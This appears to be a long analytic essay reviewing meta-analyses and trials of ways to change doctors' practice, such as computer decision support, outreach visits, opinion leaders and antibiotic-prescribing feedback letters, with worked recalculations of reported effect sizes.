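Kwan and colleagues illustrate the result with the median adherence in the control groups, which was 39.4%. Adding 5.8 percentage points raises it to about 45%. Out of 1,000 patients, 394 would get the recommended care without decision support and 452 with it. Of the 606 patients who would otherwise have gone without this care, 58 would get it, or just under a tenth, and 548 would still miss out.

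Choosing more favourable figures does not change this much. When Kwan and colleagues used only the largest improvement in each trial, the average rose to 8.5 points, which would bring adherence to about 48%. That is an optimistic figure, because the best of several outcomes is often partly luck. They also calculated an odds ratio of 1.43. Applied to a baseline of 39.4%, it likewise predicts about 48%:

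odds before = 39.4 ÷ 60.6 = 0.650

odds after = 0.650 × 1.43 = 0.930

adherence after = 0.930 ÷ 1.930 = 48.2%

This is a gain of 8.8 points, while the other estimate from the same trials is 5.8. The two can differ partly because a gain of a few percentage points from a very low baseline produces a large odds ratio.

Adherence in the control groups varied widely, with a median of 39.4% and an IQR of 17.3% to 62.3%. In the highest quarter of trials, most patients were already getting the recommended care. The median is not an estimate of how well doctors practise in general, because researchers have little reason to test decision support on something that nearly every doctor already does.

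### Why the researchers pooled such different results

The trials' results varied far more than chance would explain (I² = 76%). In the top quarter of trials, adherence improved by 10 to 62 points.

Kwan and colleagues acknowledge that researchers should generally not pool results this varied, and cite advice against it when I² is above 50%. Pooling can make the likely effect of a new system seem more precise than it is. A quarter of the trials had results of 10 points or more, but a hospital manager who reads "5.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 7.6%" may expect a new system to achieve between 4 and 7.6 points.

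They pooled the trials anyway to show how little we can learn from this large literature about when decision support works. They tested 28 features of the software and the trials, and a few were associated with larger effects, but combining the strongest predictors in one model barely changed the heterogeneity. They concluded that achieving a worthwhile improvement is still "largely a case of trial and error".

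This is a reasonable defence. Without a pooled model, the researchers could not have tested whether the features explained the variation. But the mean is a poor summary of what a typical system does. Suppose, for simplicity, that every trial counts equally. If the top quarter of trials gained at least 10 points each and the overall mean was 5.8, the other three quarters can have gained no more than 4.4 points on average. If the top quarter averaged 20 points, the rest averaged only about 1:

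(5.8 − 0.25 × 20) ÷ 0.75 = 1.07

A median and interquartile range would help to show which of these is closer to the truth. The average of 5.8 points may be far from what a single hospital would gain, so the hospital would do better to introduce the system in some wards first and measure the effect.

### Estimates since 2020

Tsang, Planner and colleagues (2026), in *Digital patient safety interventions in primary care*, pooled 74 randomised trials published up to June 2025. About 80% of the trials included decision support. The researchers counted reminders, feedback and anything aimed at patients as separate components, and compared interventions with one component to those with several. They reported only odds ratios, which the last column of the table converts into percentage points using the 39.4% baseline from Kwan and colleagues.

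| Outcome | Components | Comparisons | Odds ratio (95% CI) | Gain from 39.4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe prescribing | One | 18 | 1.30 (1.10 to 1.54) | 6.4 points |
| Safe prescribing | Several | 36 | 1.58 (1.32 to 1.89) | 11.3 points |
| Other practices, such as timely tests | One | 7 | 1.37 (1.02 to 1.83) | 7.7 points |
| Other practices, such as timely tests | Several | 33 | 1.91 (1.64 to 2.23) | 16.0 points |

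The gains for single components are similar to those in the 2020 meta-analysis, and packages did better. This is compatible with the finding that reminders achieve less when researchers add them to other strategies. Most of these trials compared the whole package with usual care, and a package can beat a single strategy even if each new part adds less than it would have achieved alone.

The larger figures are probably too high. Tsang and colleagues found signs that small trials had reported larger effects, and for some cluster trials they used the published data without correcting for clustering. When they kept only the trials with a low risk of bias, the overall odds ratio fell from 1.46 to 1.27 for prescribing and from 1.77 to 1.40 for other practices. From a baseline of 39.4%, the gain falls from 9.3 to 5.8 percentage points for prescribing and from 14.1 to 8.3 for other practices, about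 two fifths in each case, although they describe the prescribing result as similar and the other as slightly lower. Heterogeneity was even greater than in the 2020 analysis, with an I² above 96% for both outcomes.

Reviews of a single clinical problem have few trials to work with, though their answers might be more consistent. *Effectiveness of clinical decision support in fall prevention among older adults* reports that all eight results on adherence favoured decision support. This count shows the direction of the effect but not its size, and three of the eight studies were not randomised.

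*Clinical decision support systems to optimize adherence to anticoagulant guidelines* pooled nine randomised trials with 25,573 patients who had atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that often requires anticoagulants, drugs that prevent blood clots. Decision support did not significantly change how many patients received these drugs. The relative increase was 6%, with a confidence interval from a 2% decrease to a 14% increase. If half of the patients would have received the drugs anyway, that is a gain of 3 percentage points, with a range from a loss of 1 to a gain of 7. The average gain of 4.4 points for prescribing in the 2020 meta-analysis falls within that range.

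## Systematic reviews of outreach visits and opinion leaders

Outreach visits and opinion leaders work through personal persuasion, unlike feedback and reminders. In Cochrane reviews, the median gain in adherence was 5.6 percentage points for outreach visits and 10.8 for opinion leaders. The figure for opinion leaders comes from fewer trials, most of which combined opinion leaders with other strategies.

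### Outreach visits up to 2007

The 2007 Cochrane review *Educational outreach visits to change health care professional care for patients* covers 69 trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. Its main result uses the 28 trials that measured adherence beforehand, had a low or moderate risk of bias, and compared visits (alone or with other strategies) with no intervention. Across 34 comparisons, the median adjusted risk difference was 5.6 percentage points (IQR 3.0 to 9.0).

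Half of these comparisons concerned prescribing, where the median was 4.8 points (IQR 3.0 to 6.5). For other kinds of behaviour, the median was 6.0 points (IQR 3.6 to 16.0), and the results varied more. SUPPORT Summaries' *Do educational outreach visits improve health professional practice and patient outcomes?* (2016), a digest of the review, accordingly rates the certainty of the evidence as high for prescribing and moderate for other practices.

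One likely reason for the difference is that "everything else" covers very different tasks, from advising smokers to quit to managing diabetes. A doctor can usually change a prescription alone and at once, but good diabetes care also takes nurses' time, repeat appointments and the patient's cooperation. A visit may achieve a lot in a practice that has all of these and very little in one that does not. SUPPORT Summaries describe a trial in which visits plus a prevention coordinator improved the care of patients at risk of heart disease by 39% compared with visits alone.

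How practice is measured may also affect the results. Prescribing data show fairly reliably which drugs a doctor chose, whereas a record of smoking advice depends on the doctor writing it down. If a visit prompts doctors to record advice they were already giving, adherence will seem to rise.

The Cochrane reviewers tested eight features of the trials in a meta-regression, but none convincingly explained the variation. With only 31 comparisons, there were about four for each feature. Chance may also be the explanation, since an IQR based on 17 results can easily be too narrow, and later trials suggest that this one was.

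### Outreach visits since 2007

Cochrane has not updated its review, but Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025), in *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, searched for studies of prescribing published between April 2007 and the end of 2022. They found 118 and based their results on the 36 with the lowest risk of bias, 32 of them randomised trials. The median improvement was 4.0 points (IQR 0.3 to 11.3) across 57 outcomes.

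The small drop from 4.8 points to 4.0 probably reflects the inclusion of non-randomised studies rather than a decline in the effectiveness of visits. The randomised trials alone had a median of 4.7 points, almost the same as in 2007. The newer figure also includes seven outcomes from non-randomised studies, with a median of only 0.2 points. Some of those studies counted prescriptions across a whole population. In one Norwegian city, for example, monthly prescriptions of the painkiller diclofenac fell by 1.4 per 1,000 inhabitants, which is only 0.14 percentage points, but most inhabitants would never have taken the drug.

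The IQR for the randomised trials, however, runs from 0.9 to 17.4 points, nearly five times as wide as Cochrane's range for prescribing. This is partly because Rome and colleagues counted up to four outcomes from a study separately. But effects on prescribing were also less uniform than they had looked, with a median of 6.5 points for antibiotics and for heart drugs, and 0.9 for drugs used in mental health. These differences could be due to chance, but a plausible reason for the low figure is that four of the six mental health studies tried to reduce the use of sedatives or antipsychotics in nursing homes, where staff may have no easy alternative for a distressed resident.

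Visits combined with another strategy, most often feedback, had a median effect of 5.4 points, compared with 1.6 for visits alone. Rome and colleagues recommend combining strategies and favour meeting doctors individually (6.8 points) over other formats, mainly group meetings (3.0), but neither difference in effect size was statistically significant. They base these recommendations on how many outcomes reached significance, for example 26 of 38 with another strategy and 10 of 29 without. Such counts partly depend on trial size, since a small effect can be significant in a large trial. The three trials in the 2007 review that directly compared individual and group visits had mixed results.

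Several of the researchers have a stake in the subject. Jerry Avorn ran the founding trials of outreach visits, and others work at Alosa Health, a non-profit that provides such visits. In slides for a conference on outreach, Avorn (2024) acknowledges support for the review from the US veterans' health system's own outreach service. These ties are a reason to examine the conclusions more closely than the median, which is modest. The review calls its results compelling evidence that visits are likely to bring "substantial improvements" in prescribing, but 11 of the 36 studies found no significant change in any outcome.

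Other overviews add little precision. Kunstler, Lennox and Bragge (2019), in *Changing prescribing behaviours with educational outreach*, summarised 14 reviews, including Cochrane's. They concluded that visits can change prescribing but that cheaper methods such as letters might work just as well. They also found little evidence specific to family doctors. Only two of the 14 reviews focused on family doctors, but 53 of the 69 trials in the Cochrane review involved primary care doctors or teams in the community. *The effectiveness of interventions to disseminate the results*, a review of ways to spread the findings of clinical trials, reports that outreach improved prescribing in three of four studies.

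### Opinion leaders

The median effect of 10.8 points (IQR 3.5 to 14.6) that Flodgren and colleagues report comes from 18 of their 24 trials. It covers any programme that included an opinion leader, whatever else the programme contained and whatever the control group received. Four narrower comparisons separate these cases:

| Comparison | Trials | Median gain (points) | IQR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader alone, against no intervention | 5 | 9.15 | −0.3 to 15 |
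| Leader alone, against one other strategy | 2 | 13.8 | 12 to 15.5 (full range) |
| Leader plus other strategies, against the same strategies | 5 | 7.1 | −1.4 to 19 |
| Leader plus other strategies, against no intervention | 10 | 10.25 | 0.6 to 15.75 |

The 7.1-point figure is the most useful for a health service that already uses other strategies, because both groups received the same help apart from the leader. Flodgren and colleagues also think it may be closer to the leader's true effect than the figure for whole packages. But it is very imprecise. Its IQR starts below zero, so at least one of the five trials must have found lower adherence with a leader than without.

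The figure for leaders alone against no intervention is a weaker test than it looks. Three of its five trials date from the 1980s and have a high risk of bias. In a fourth, the leaders only signed summaries of the evidence, which the researchers faxed to doctors.

Bias does not obviously explain the large overall median. Trials with a low risk of bias had a median of 11.5 points, and the rest had a median of 11.0. Small and large trials also had similar effects. This is mildly reassuring because small trials with disappointing results are the most likely to go unpublished, but Flodgren and colleagues could not test directly for missing trials.

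Most of the researchers identified opinion leaders by the sociometric method, surveying clinicians about their colleagues as the Ontario team did. Response rates ranged from 30% to 67%, and in a hospital where two thirds of the staff do not reply, the survey may miss the people they respect. Most of the other trials used the informant method, in which researchers asked a few well-informed people who the influential colleagues were. Median effects were 10 points with the sociometric method and 11 with the informant method. The cheaper informant method may therefore work just as well, but no trial in the review compared the two directly.

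Much less is known about what the leaders did after they were chosen. Only six of the 24 trial reports clearly state how often leaders were in contact with their colleagues. Two more give an unclear description, and 16 give none. Many also omit whether the leader lectured, taught in small groups or talked to people in the corridor. Flodgren and colleagues had planned to compare formal with informal teaching, on the theory that leaders are effective because of their informal influence, but had too little information to do so.

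In three trials, the opinion leaders' only contribution was to sign advice about individual patients, which was faxed to each patient's doctor. Two of these trials found no effect. The third found one, but it also included reminders and education for patients. An opinion leader's signature alone may not be enough to change practice, though two trials are too few to be sure.

Even an active, well-chosen opinion leader can influence only what clinicians control. In one trial, leaders encouraged nurses to help women through labour with fewer epidurals. Many women may have wanted an epidural, in which case persuading the nurses would have changed little.

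### Educational meetings and printed materials

Health services more often use two simpler methods, inviting clinicians to courses and sending them reading material. Cochrane's 2021 review, *Continuing education meetings and workshops*, covers 215 trials. In 65 comparisons with no intervention, meetings raised adherence by a median of 4.0 percentage points (IQR 0.29 to 13.0) and a mean of 6.8. Gains tended to be smaller for complex behaviours.

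The confidence interval for that mean, 6.62 to 6.97, is far too narrow to take at face value. If the 65 results were roughly bell-shaped, an IQR of 12.7 points would imply a standard deviation of about 9.4, and a simple mean would be uncertain by more than 2 points either way:

1.96 × 9.4 ÷ √65 = 2.3

An interval of about 4.5 to 9.1 would be more realistic. The published interval seems to reflect the number of observations within the trials but not the differences between trials.

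The 2020 Cochrane review *Printed educational materials for healthcare professional practice and patient health* covers guidelines, journal articles and similar documents. In randomised trials, these materials raised adherence by a median of 4 percentage points (IQR 1 to 9) compared with no intervention. The median in the 2012 edition was 2 points.

### Why the medians do not rank the strategies

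The table gives the latest headline figures for each strategy.

| Strategy | Search ended | Results summarised | Median gain (points) | IQR | Pooled mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | June 2020 | 558 outcomes | 2.7 | 0.0 to 8.6 | 6.2 |
| Manual paper reminders | December 2018 | 39 comparisons | 8.45 | 2.54 to 20.58 | – |
| Computer-generated paper reminders | September 2016 | 40 comparisons | 6.8 | 3.8 to 17.5 | – |
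| On-screen reminders | July 2008 | 32 comparisons | 4.2 | 0.8 to 18.8 | – |
| On-screen decision support | August 2019 | 122 trials | – | – | 5.8 |
| Outreach visits, all behaviours | March 2007 | 34 comparisons | 5.6 | 3.0 to 9.0 | – |
| Outreach visits, prescribing only | December 2022 | 57 outcomes | 4.0 | 0.3 to 11.3 | – |
| Opinion leaders | July 2018 | 21 comparisons | 10.8 | 3.5 to 14.6 | – |
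| Educational meetings | November 2016 | 65 comparisons | 4.0 | 0.29 to 13.0 | 6.8 |
| Printed materials | February 2019 | at most 32 trials | 4 | 1 to 9 | – |

The ranges overlap too heavily to conclude that opinion leaders work four times as well as feedback, or that a leaflet does as much good as a course. A gain of 5 points falls within the interquartile range (IQR) of every strategy for which the table gives one. Flodgren and colleagues nevertheless compare their median with earlier figures for feedback, outreach visits and printed materials, and judge opinion leaders to be comparable or sometimes superior.

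Some of the differences come from how reviewers counted outcomes. The median for feedback is probably low partly because reviewers counted every outcome separately. The control groups also differ, since "no intervention" in the outreach review could include printed materials. If those materials improve practice by a few points on their own, the outreach median understates the effect of visits compared with nothing.

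Researchers also tested the strategies in different settings and on different problems. Most outreach trials took place in primary care, and half of the main comparisons concerned prescribing, whereas 17 of the 24 opinion leader trials took place in hospitals, on matters such as cancer surgery and childbirth. A respected colleague may have more influence in a hospital, where staff work side by side, than in a scattered group of family practices. The possible improvement also depends on the baseline, because no strategy can add more than 10 percentage points to a practice that clinicians already follow 90% of the time.

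The categories also overlap. In 19 hospitals in Argentina and Uruguay, researchers tried to get birth attendants to give oxytocin, a drug that prevents heavy bleeding after birth. They recruited teams of opinion leaders, who trained their colleagues individually, and added feedback and posted reminders. Use of the drug rose by 67.5 percentage points. Flodgren's review counts the trial as evidence for opinion leaders, and the review by Rome and colleagues counts it as evidence for outreach visits, but the trial cannot show which part of the package caused the increase.

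Finally, the searches ended as much as 15 years apart, and the reviewers applied different quality standards. For example, the main outreach result excludes trials with a high risk of bias, while the opinion leader result includes them.

### Trials that compare strategies directly

A fair comparison needs a trial that randomises similar clinicians to different strategies for the same problem. Few such trials exist, and those on opinion leaders are old and small. In 16 Canadian hospitals, opinion leaders were 15.5 points better than feedback at getting doctors to offer women a vaginal birth after an earlier caesarean. On six wards of a Hong Kong hospital, nurses' care of urinary catheters was 12 points better with opinion leaders than with a standard lecture. The review by Flodgren and colleagues had no baseline measurement from either trial, and one unusually good ward could account for much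 of the gap in the Hong Kong trial. In the Minnesota trial of breast cancer surgery, hospitals with opinion leaders improved no more than hospitals with feedback.

The 2007 Cochrane review found eight trials comparing outreach visits with another strategy, usually feedback, and concluded that visits were slightly more effective. SUPPORT Summaries rate this evidence as low certainty and add that the advantage was about as large as that of visits over no intervention. Taken literally, that would mean feedback had almost no effect in these trials, which is hard to reconcile with the much larger body of trials on feedback.

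Later trials were less favourable to visits. Rome and colleagues list several in which the control group also received something:

- In 98 Irish practices, a visit added to a mailed report on the doctor's own prescribing made no significant difference to the use of antibiotics or heart drugs.
- In 72 British practices, pharmacists' visits changed the choice of antidepressants no more than guidelines sent by post.
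- In 42 Connecticut nursing homes, antipsychotic use did not differ significantly between homes that received a mailed toolkit, the toolkit with feedback, or both of these with visits.
- In 14 American practices, on-screen alerts reduced prescriptions of heavily marketed sleeping pills about as much alone as with a group teaching session.

*The use of external change agents to promote quality improvement* describes a similar result in 15 American clinics, where group sessions added nothing to on-screen alerts about drug interactions. Each of these trials could have missed a gain of a few points. Together they make it doubtful that a visit improves prescribing much when doctors already have a report, a guideline or an alert.

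A trial with 53 primary care doctors in Boston appears to be an exception. All the doctors had an electronic registry of their patients on long-term opioids. Those who also had a visit from an expert and a nurse's help followed the prescribing guideline 29 percentage points more often. The nurse monitored patients throughout, while the expert visited once, so the nurse may well account for most of the difference.

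## Individual trials with large, small and no effects

Printed reminders in one American clinic more than doubled how often doctors acted on problems in their patients' records. In two Swiss trials, researchers sent thousands of doctors regular feedback on their antibiotic prescribing, with little or no effect. The details of such trials suggest why results differ so much, but most explanations are inferences, because few researchers measured why doctors did or didn't change.

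### Reminders of things doctors meant to do

For *Protocol-based computer reminders, the quality of care and the non-perfectability of man* (1976), McDonald programmed a clinic's computer with 390 rules from the medical literature. Most of the rules dealt with conditions that drugs treat or cause, such as high blood pressure and liver damage. When a patient's record matched a rule, the computer printed a suggestion for the doctor to check a symptom, order a test or change a treatment.

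The participants were residents, doctors still training in their specialty. One group received the suggestions for about two months while another worked without them, and then the groups swapped. McDonald reports that the doctors acted on 51% of 327 events with a suggestion and 22% of 385 events without one. That gain of 29 percentage points is far above Cochrane's median of 11.0 for computer-generated paper reminders used alone.

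McDonald blamed the missed events on the limits of human attention, because a busy doctor cannot check every fact in a record against every rule. The results fit this explanation. Third-year residents did not do significantly better than first-year residents, although they presumably knew more. Which group received the suggestions first also made no significant difference. If the suggestions had taught doctors something, those who began with them should have kept doing better after the suggestions stopped.

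McDonald, Wilson and McCabe (1980) later tested the explanation more directly in *Physician response to computer reminders*. They added references to the medical literature to some of the reminders and kept copies of the articles close at hand. The references did not significantly change how often doctors responded, and the doctors did not read the articles, although any who doubted the advice would have had a reason to.

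In *Postscript on the Non-Perfectibility of Man*, Tang suggests that doctors accepted the computer easily because its rules matched what they already intended to do. Many of the suggestions were easy to act on, since ordering a test takes little time. Novelty may have helped too, because doctors in 1976 had not spent years dismissing alerts. Even so, they did nothing about 49% of the events for which they had a suggestion. Some of those decisions may have been right, because a simple rule can miss a good reason for not changing a treatment.

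### Persuasion in person

Forgetting cannot explain why doctors prescribe drugs they would do better to avoid. Avorn and Soumerai (1983), in *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, studied this problem in 435 doctors in four American states, all of whom prescribed drugs the researchers considered overused: a painkiller, an antibiotic, and drugs meant to widen blood vessels.

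The researchers randomised the doctors to three groups. They offered one group visits from a pharmacist and sent them printed "unadvertisements" about the drugs. A second group received only the printed material, and a third received nothing. Doctors offered visits cut their prescribing of the drugs by 14% compared with the third group. The printed material alone did not produce a similar reduction.

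Comparison with the group given printed material separates the effect of the visit from the effect of the information that came with it. The choice of drugs probably helped the visits succeed, because a pharmacist can make a clear case against a poor drug in a few minutes and the doctor can then prescribe something else. In the British antidepressant trial in the previous section, where visits did no better than posted guidelines, doctors were choosing among drugs closer in merit.

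In the 1980s, a Canadian guideline recommended that more women attempt a vaginal birth after a caesarean. Surveys in Ontario found that at least 87% of obstetricians knew about the guideline and more than 80% agreed with it. Lomas (1993), in *Retailing Research*, argues that guidelines often improve doctors' knowledge and attitudes in this way without changing what they do, because local colleagues, patients, hospital rules and fees also influence them.

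Jonathan Lomas's team had tested this idea in the Canadian trial of opinion leaders and feedback from the previous section, published in 1991, which involved 76 doctors in 16 community hospitals. Lundgren, Smith and colleagues (2015), in *Clinician-centred interventions to increase vaginal birth after caesarean section (VBAC)*, describe what each group received:

- Doctors in the control hospitals received a copy of the guideline by post, with a short letter urging them to follow it.
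- In the feedback hospitals, each department agreed on its own criteria for caesareans, audited the records of every woman who had had one before, and met every three months to discuss the results.
- In the remaining hospitals, an opinion leader sent colleagues a binder of evidence and further information sheets, hosted a talk by an outside expert, and kept up formal and informal contact with colleagues for a year.

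Over two years, 25% of eligible women in the opinion leader group had a vaginal birth, compared with 14% in the control group and 12% in the feedback group. Doctors in the opinion leader group also let women attempt labour at a rate 46% higher than in the control group.

Feedback may have failed partly because the departments wrote their own criteria, which were based on the guideline but not identical to it, so a department could choose criteria that it already met. Obstetricians who agree with a guideline may still fear a complication or a lawsuit, and an opinion leader, a respected colleague who follows the guideline, can reassure them in a way that an audit cannot.

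The trial was too small to settle either point. The researchers counted 2,496 eligible women, or 156 per hospital on average. With the intracluster correlation of 0.05 from the first section's example, the design effect would be:

1 + 155 × 0.05 = 8.75

Opinion leaders' 11-point advantage over the control group would then have a confidence interval of about 0 to 22 points. The interval for feedback would run from a loss of about 12 points to a gain of 8, so feedback might have helped as much as it does in many other trials. The true correlation may be higher or lower, but a few unusual hospitals could have changed either result.

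### Letters to thousands of doctors

The early trials involved intensive work with small numbers of doctors. Letters cost little, so researchers can send them to doctors across a whole country and detect effects that a small trial would miss.

Hallsworth, Chadborn and colleagues (2016), in *Provision of social norm feedback to high prescribers of antibiotics*, selected 1,581 English practices whose antibiotic prescribing was in the top fifth for their area. They left out the most extreme practices, whose figures might have been errors, and randomised the rest. In September 2014, England's Chief Medical Officer wrote to all 3,227 general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors) in half of the practices. She told them that their practice prescribed more antibiotics than 80% of practices nearby, and suggested that they explain to patients how to look after themselves, offer a prescription to use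 later if needed, and discuss the problem with colleagues.

Over the next six months, the practices that received the letter dispensed 126.98 antibiotic items per 1,000 people, compared with 131.25 in the control practices, after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The difference of 3.3% (95% CI 2.3% to 4.3%) amounted to an estimated 73,406 fewer items, or about 23 per GP, which is slightly less than one a week.

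The researchers then randomised the same practices again and delivered posters and leaflets for patients to about half of them, reasoning that GPs prescribe partly because patients expect antibiotics. This time there was no significant effect, with 135.00 items per 1,000 people in practices with the posters and 133.98 in the others. Poor delivery is unlikely to explain this, because the delivery company photographed the materials on display. Patients may have learned little new from a poster about using antibiotics carefully, whereas GPs who received the letter learned something new about their own practice.

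High prescribers have the most room to improve, so it was unclear whether a letter would also work with ordinary doctors. *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing* (Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues, 2024) included family doctors in Ontario whatever their prescribing rate, as long as they treated enough older patients to make feedback meaningful. The analysis covered 5,046 doctors, four fifths of whom had received a letter in January 2022 and the same letter a month later.

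The letter compared the doctor's prescribing rate for patients aged 65 and over with the Ontario median and the rate of the lowest-prescribing quarter of doctors. It also included a table showing how long to treat common infections. The next table gives the results over six months.

| Prescriptions per 1,000 visits | No letter | Letter | Relative reduction (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All antibiotics | 59.4 | 56.0 | 5% (4% to 6%) |
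| Probably unnecessary | 8.6 | 7.5 | 11% (8% to 14%) |
| Longer than seven days | 16.5 | 13.7 | 15% (13% to 17%) |
| Broad-spectrum | 28.4 | 26.0 | 6% (5% to 8%) |

These reductions are relative to the control group. Prescribing rose in both groups as respiratory infections returned after the pandemic, but the letter made the rise smaller. In a before-and-after study with no control group, the letter would have appeared to increase prescribing.

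The largest effect was on long courses of antibiotics. Schwartz and colleagues think some doctors did not know how short a course can be, which a table can show them. The decision to start an antibiotic also depends on habit, what the patient seems to expect, and fear of missing a serious infection.

Few doctors seem to have read the letter. The researchers phoned a random sample of 135 recipients and reached 59, of whom only 18 (31%) confirmed that they had received it. If the other doctors did not change at all, the 5% average would mean a reduction of about 16% among those who remembered the letter:

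5% ÷ 0.31 = 16%

This estimate probably overstates the effect of reading the letter, because some doctors may have read it and forgotten it by the time of the calls, about a year after the letters went out.

Schwartz and colleagues also tried to improve the letter. To counter the objection that a doctor's own patients are sicker, they adjusted the figures in half of the letters for factors such as age and illness. Doctors who got the adjusted figures prescribed 1% more than the others (95% CI 0% to 3%). The adjustment may have made the letter harder to understand or reinforced doctors' belief that their own patients are different. Adding information about the harms of antibiotics made no difference. The two changes unexpectedly seemed to interact, so both results are uncertain.

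The letter may also have affected patients it did not mention. CIDRAP's *Canadian study highlights broader 'spillover' effect of antibiotic stewardship* describes a later analysis suggesting that the doctors' prescribing changed in a broader population as well as in patients over 65.

*Pragmatic randomised trial assessing the impact of peer comparison and therapeutic recommendations* (Carney, Maclure and colleagues, 2024) covered more than 5,000 family doctors in British Columbia. Doctors received figures comparing how often they and their peers chose the recommended antibiotics for uncomplicated bladder infections, along with educational material and data on local antibiotic resistance. Their choice of drugs improved. Switching antibiotics is a simpler change than the Ontario trial asked for, because doctors do not have to send patients home without a prescription, which was one of the main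 obstacles in that trial.

### Similar feedback without a clear effect

*Provision of social norms feedback to general practices* reported that a later English letter had no effect on prescribing. The trial included practices whose prescribing had grown by more than 4% a year for two years, even if it was not especially high. In March 2018, half of these practices received a letter saying that 80% of practices in England had reduced their prescribing or kept it stable, and the other half received no letter.

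A GP whose practice prescribes an average amount can reasonably ignore a recent rise, but a place in the top fifth for prescribing is harder to dismiss. The timing may also have mattered, because the first English letter arrived just before the winter increase in prescribing and this one arrived near its end. However, the Ontario letter also missed the early winter peak and still had an effect.

In *Personalized prescription feedback to reduce antibiotic overuse in primary care*, Hemkens, Saccilotto and colleagues (2016) planned a Swiss trial with 2,900 doctors who prescribed a lot of antibiotics. Every three months for two years, half of them received a one-page chart comparing their antibiotic prescriptions per 100 consultations with the adjusted average for other doctors. According to *Effectiveness and safety of electronically delivered prescribing feedback and decision support*, the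 report of a British trial, the Swiss results published in 2017 showed no difference in overall prescribing between the groups in either year. Prescribing to adults aged 19 to 65 seemed to fall, but not consistently.

A second Swiss trial, which Soheila Aghlmandi and colleagues published in 2023, also found little or no effect. Its protocol, *Antibiotic prescription monitoring and feedback in primary care in Switzerland*, describes more detailed feedback. Doctors received their yearly rate, their monthly rates for the same season of the previous year, and a breakdown by type of antibiotic, each compared with their peers' figures. Each mailing also contained a different call to action.

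Researchers have offered several explanations for the Swiss results, and the English and Canadian trials count against some of them:

- **Infrequent feedback.** The British report notes that the first Swiss team sent feedback only every three months, while its own trial did so monthly. But the successful English letter went out once, and the Ontario doctors got the same letter twice.
- **Old data.** In the second Swiss trial, slow insurance records meant that the yearly figures were about nine months out of date. The newest figures in the Ontario letter were more than ten months old.
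- **Little to correct.** Swiss doctors prescribe few antibiotics by international standards. This is plausible, but the third of Ontario doctors who prescribed least still cut their prescribing by 4%, compared with 7% for the third who prescribed most.
- **Vague or complicated feedback.** Schwartz and colleagues suggest that doctors ignore feedback that is too subtle or has too many figures. The second Swiss mailing had many comparisons. The first was a single chart, but it showed only the average of other doctors and set no better target.

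Low prescribing and unclear feedback are the best of these explanations, though no trial has tested them against each other in Switzerland. The difference between countries may also be smaller than it looks. If feedback reduced Swiss prescribing by 1% or 2%, even a trial with 2,900 doctors could easily report no effect.

### A written reason for each prescription

Daniella Meeker and colleagues (2016) tested feedback alongside two ways of influencing doctors as they wrote prescriptions. The trial included 248 clinicians in 47 practices in Boston and Los Angeles and covered respiratory infections that antibiotics do not help. In the protocol, *Use of behavioral economics and social psychology to improve treatment*, the researchers write that most earlier attempts to change prescribing assumed doctors did not know the guidelines, whereas they expected social pressure to work better.

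EBSCO's *Behavioral Interventions Help Reduce Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescriptions for Acute Respiratory Infections* describes three strategies. "Suggested alternatives" was an on-screen warning with a list of other treatments. "Accountable justification" required a doctor who prescribed an antibiotic to type a reason into the patient's record. "Peer comparison" sent doctors emails comparing their rate of unnecessary prescriptions with that of the best performers. The researchers randomised each practice to none, one, two or all three.

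The figures in the table come from MDedge's *Behavioral interventions cut inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* and, for suggested alternatives, from Balbi's *Interventions Cut Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*. The last column gives the trial's own estimates of how much further prescribing fell than in the control group.

| Group | Unnecessary prescribing before | After 18 months | Extra fall, in points (95% CI) |
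|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | – |
| Suggested alternatives | 22% | 6% | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |
| Accountable justification | 23.2% | 5.2% | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Peer comparison | 19.9% | 3.7% | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |

The control group improved by 11 points, more than any of the strategies added. Jeffrey Gerber, in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important*, points out that these doctors knew that researchers were monitoring their prescribing and may have prescribed less as a result. In Ontario, by contrast, doctors in the control group heard about the study only in a letter that let them opt out.

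*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* piloted the same three strategies after all the clinicians had completed an educational module. Their unnecessary prescribing then fell from 24.7% to 5.2%, but none of the strategies was significantly associated with this fall. Without a control group, the fall could have been wrongly attributed to the strategies.

Doctors can also lower their rate of "unnecessary" prescriptions by changing the diagnosis, for example by recording a cold as sinusitis, for which antibiotics are sometimes appropriate. This probably does not explain most of the improvement in the pilot, because prescribing for all respiratory infections combined fell from 38.7% to 24.2%, and relabeling alone would not have changed that figure.

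The improvement in the control group left less for the strategies to achieve. Control doctors still prescribed unnecessarily at 13.1% of visits. The extra reduction was 7.0 percentage points with accountable justification, about half of that rate, and 5.2 points with peer comparison, about 40%. The Ontario letter reduced unnecessary prescribing by 11%. Doctors in Ontario could leave the letter unopened, but doctors in Boston or Los Angeles could not easily avoid an on-screen request for a reason. The reason also stayed in the patient's record, where colleagues might read it.

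Meeker's team concluded that accountable justification and peer comparison worked, but did not conclude that suggested alternatives did. However, the estimates for suggested alternatives and peer comparison are almost identical, and the estimate for suggested alternatives is non-significant only because its confidence interval is slightly wider. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that peer comparison worked better than suggested alternatives.

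### What a pooled average hides

Reviewers would count both McDonald's printed suggestions and Meeker's suggested alternatives as reminders, but an average of their effects, 29 points and 5 points, would describe neither trial. McDonald's doctors had overlooked something they were willing to do, while Meeker's were about to do something many of them knew was wrong.

Pooled averages also leave out how many decisions a strategy reaches. The Ontario letter had almost no effect on the scale of the Cochrane reviews. Most visits have nothing to do with infections, so a 5% cut in antibiotic prescriptions affected only 0.3% of visits. However, the letter went to thousands of doctors, each with about 613 visits from older patients in six months.

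| Trial | Effect | Reach | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| McDonald, reminders | 29 points | 327 events | 95 more responses |
| Schwartz and colleagues, letter | 0.3 points | 2.5 million visits | 7,300 fewer prescriptions |
| Hallsworth and colleagues, letter | 3.3% relative reduction | 3,227 GPs | 73,400 fewer items |

The totals show how much a small effect can add up to, but they are not a count of improved decisions, because patients may have needed some of the missing prescriptions.

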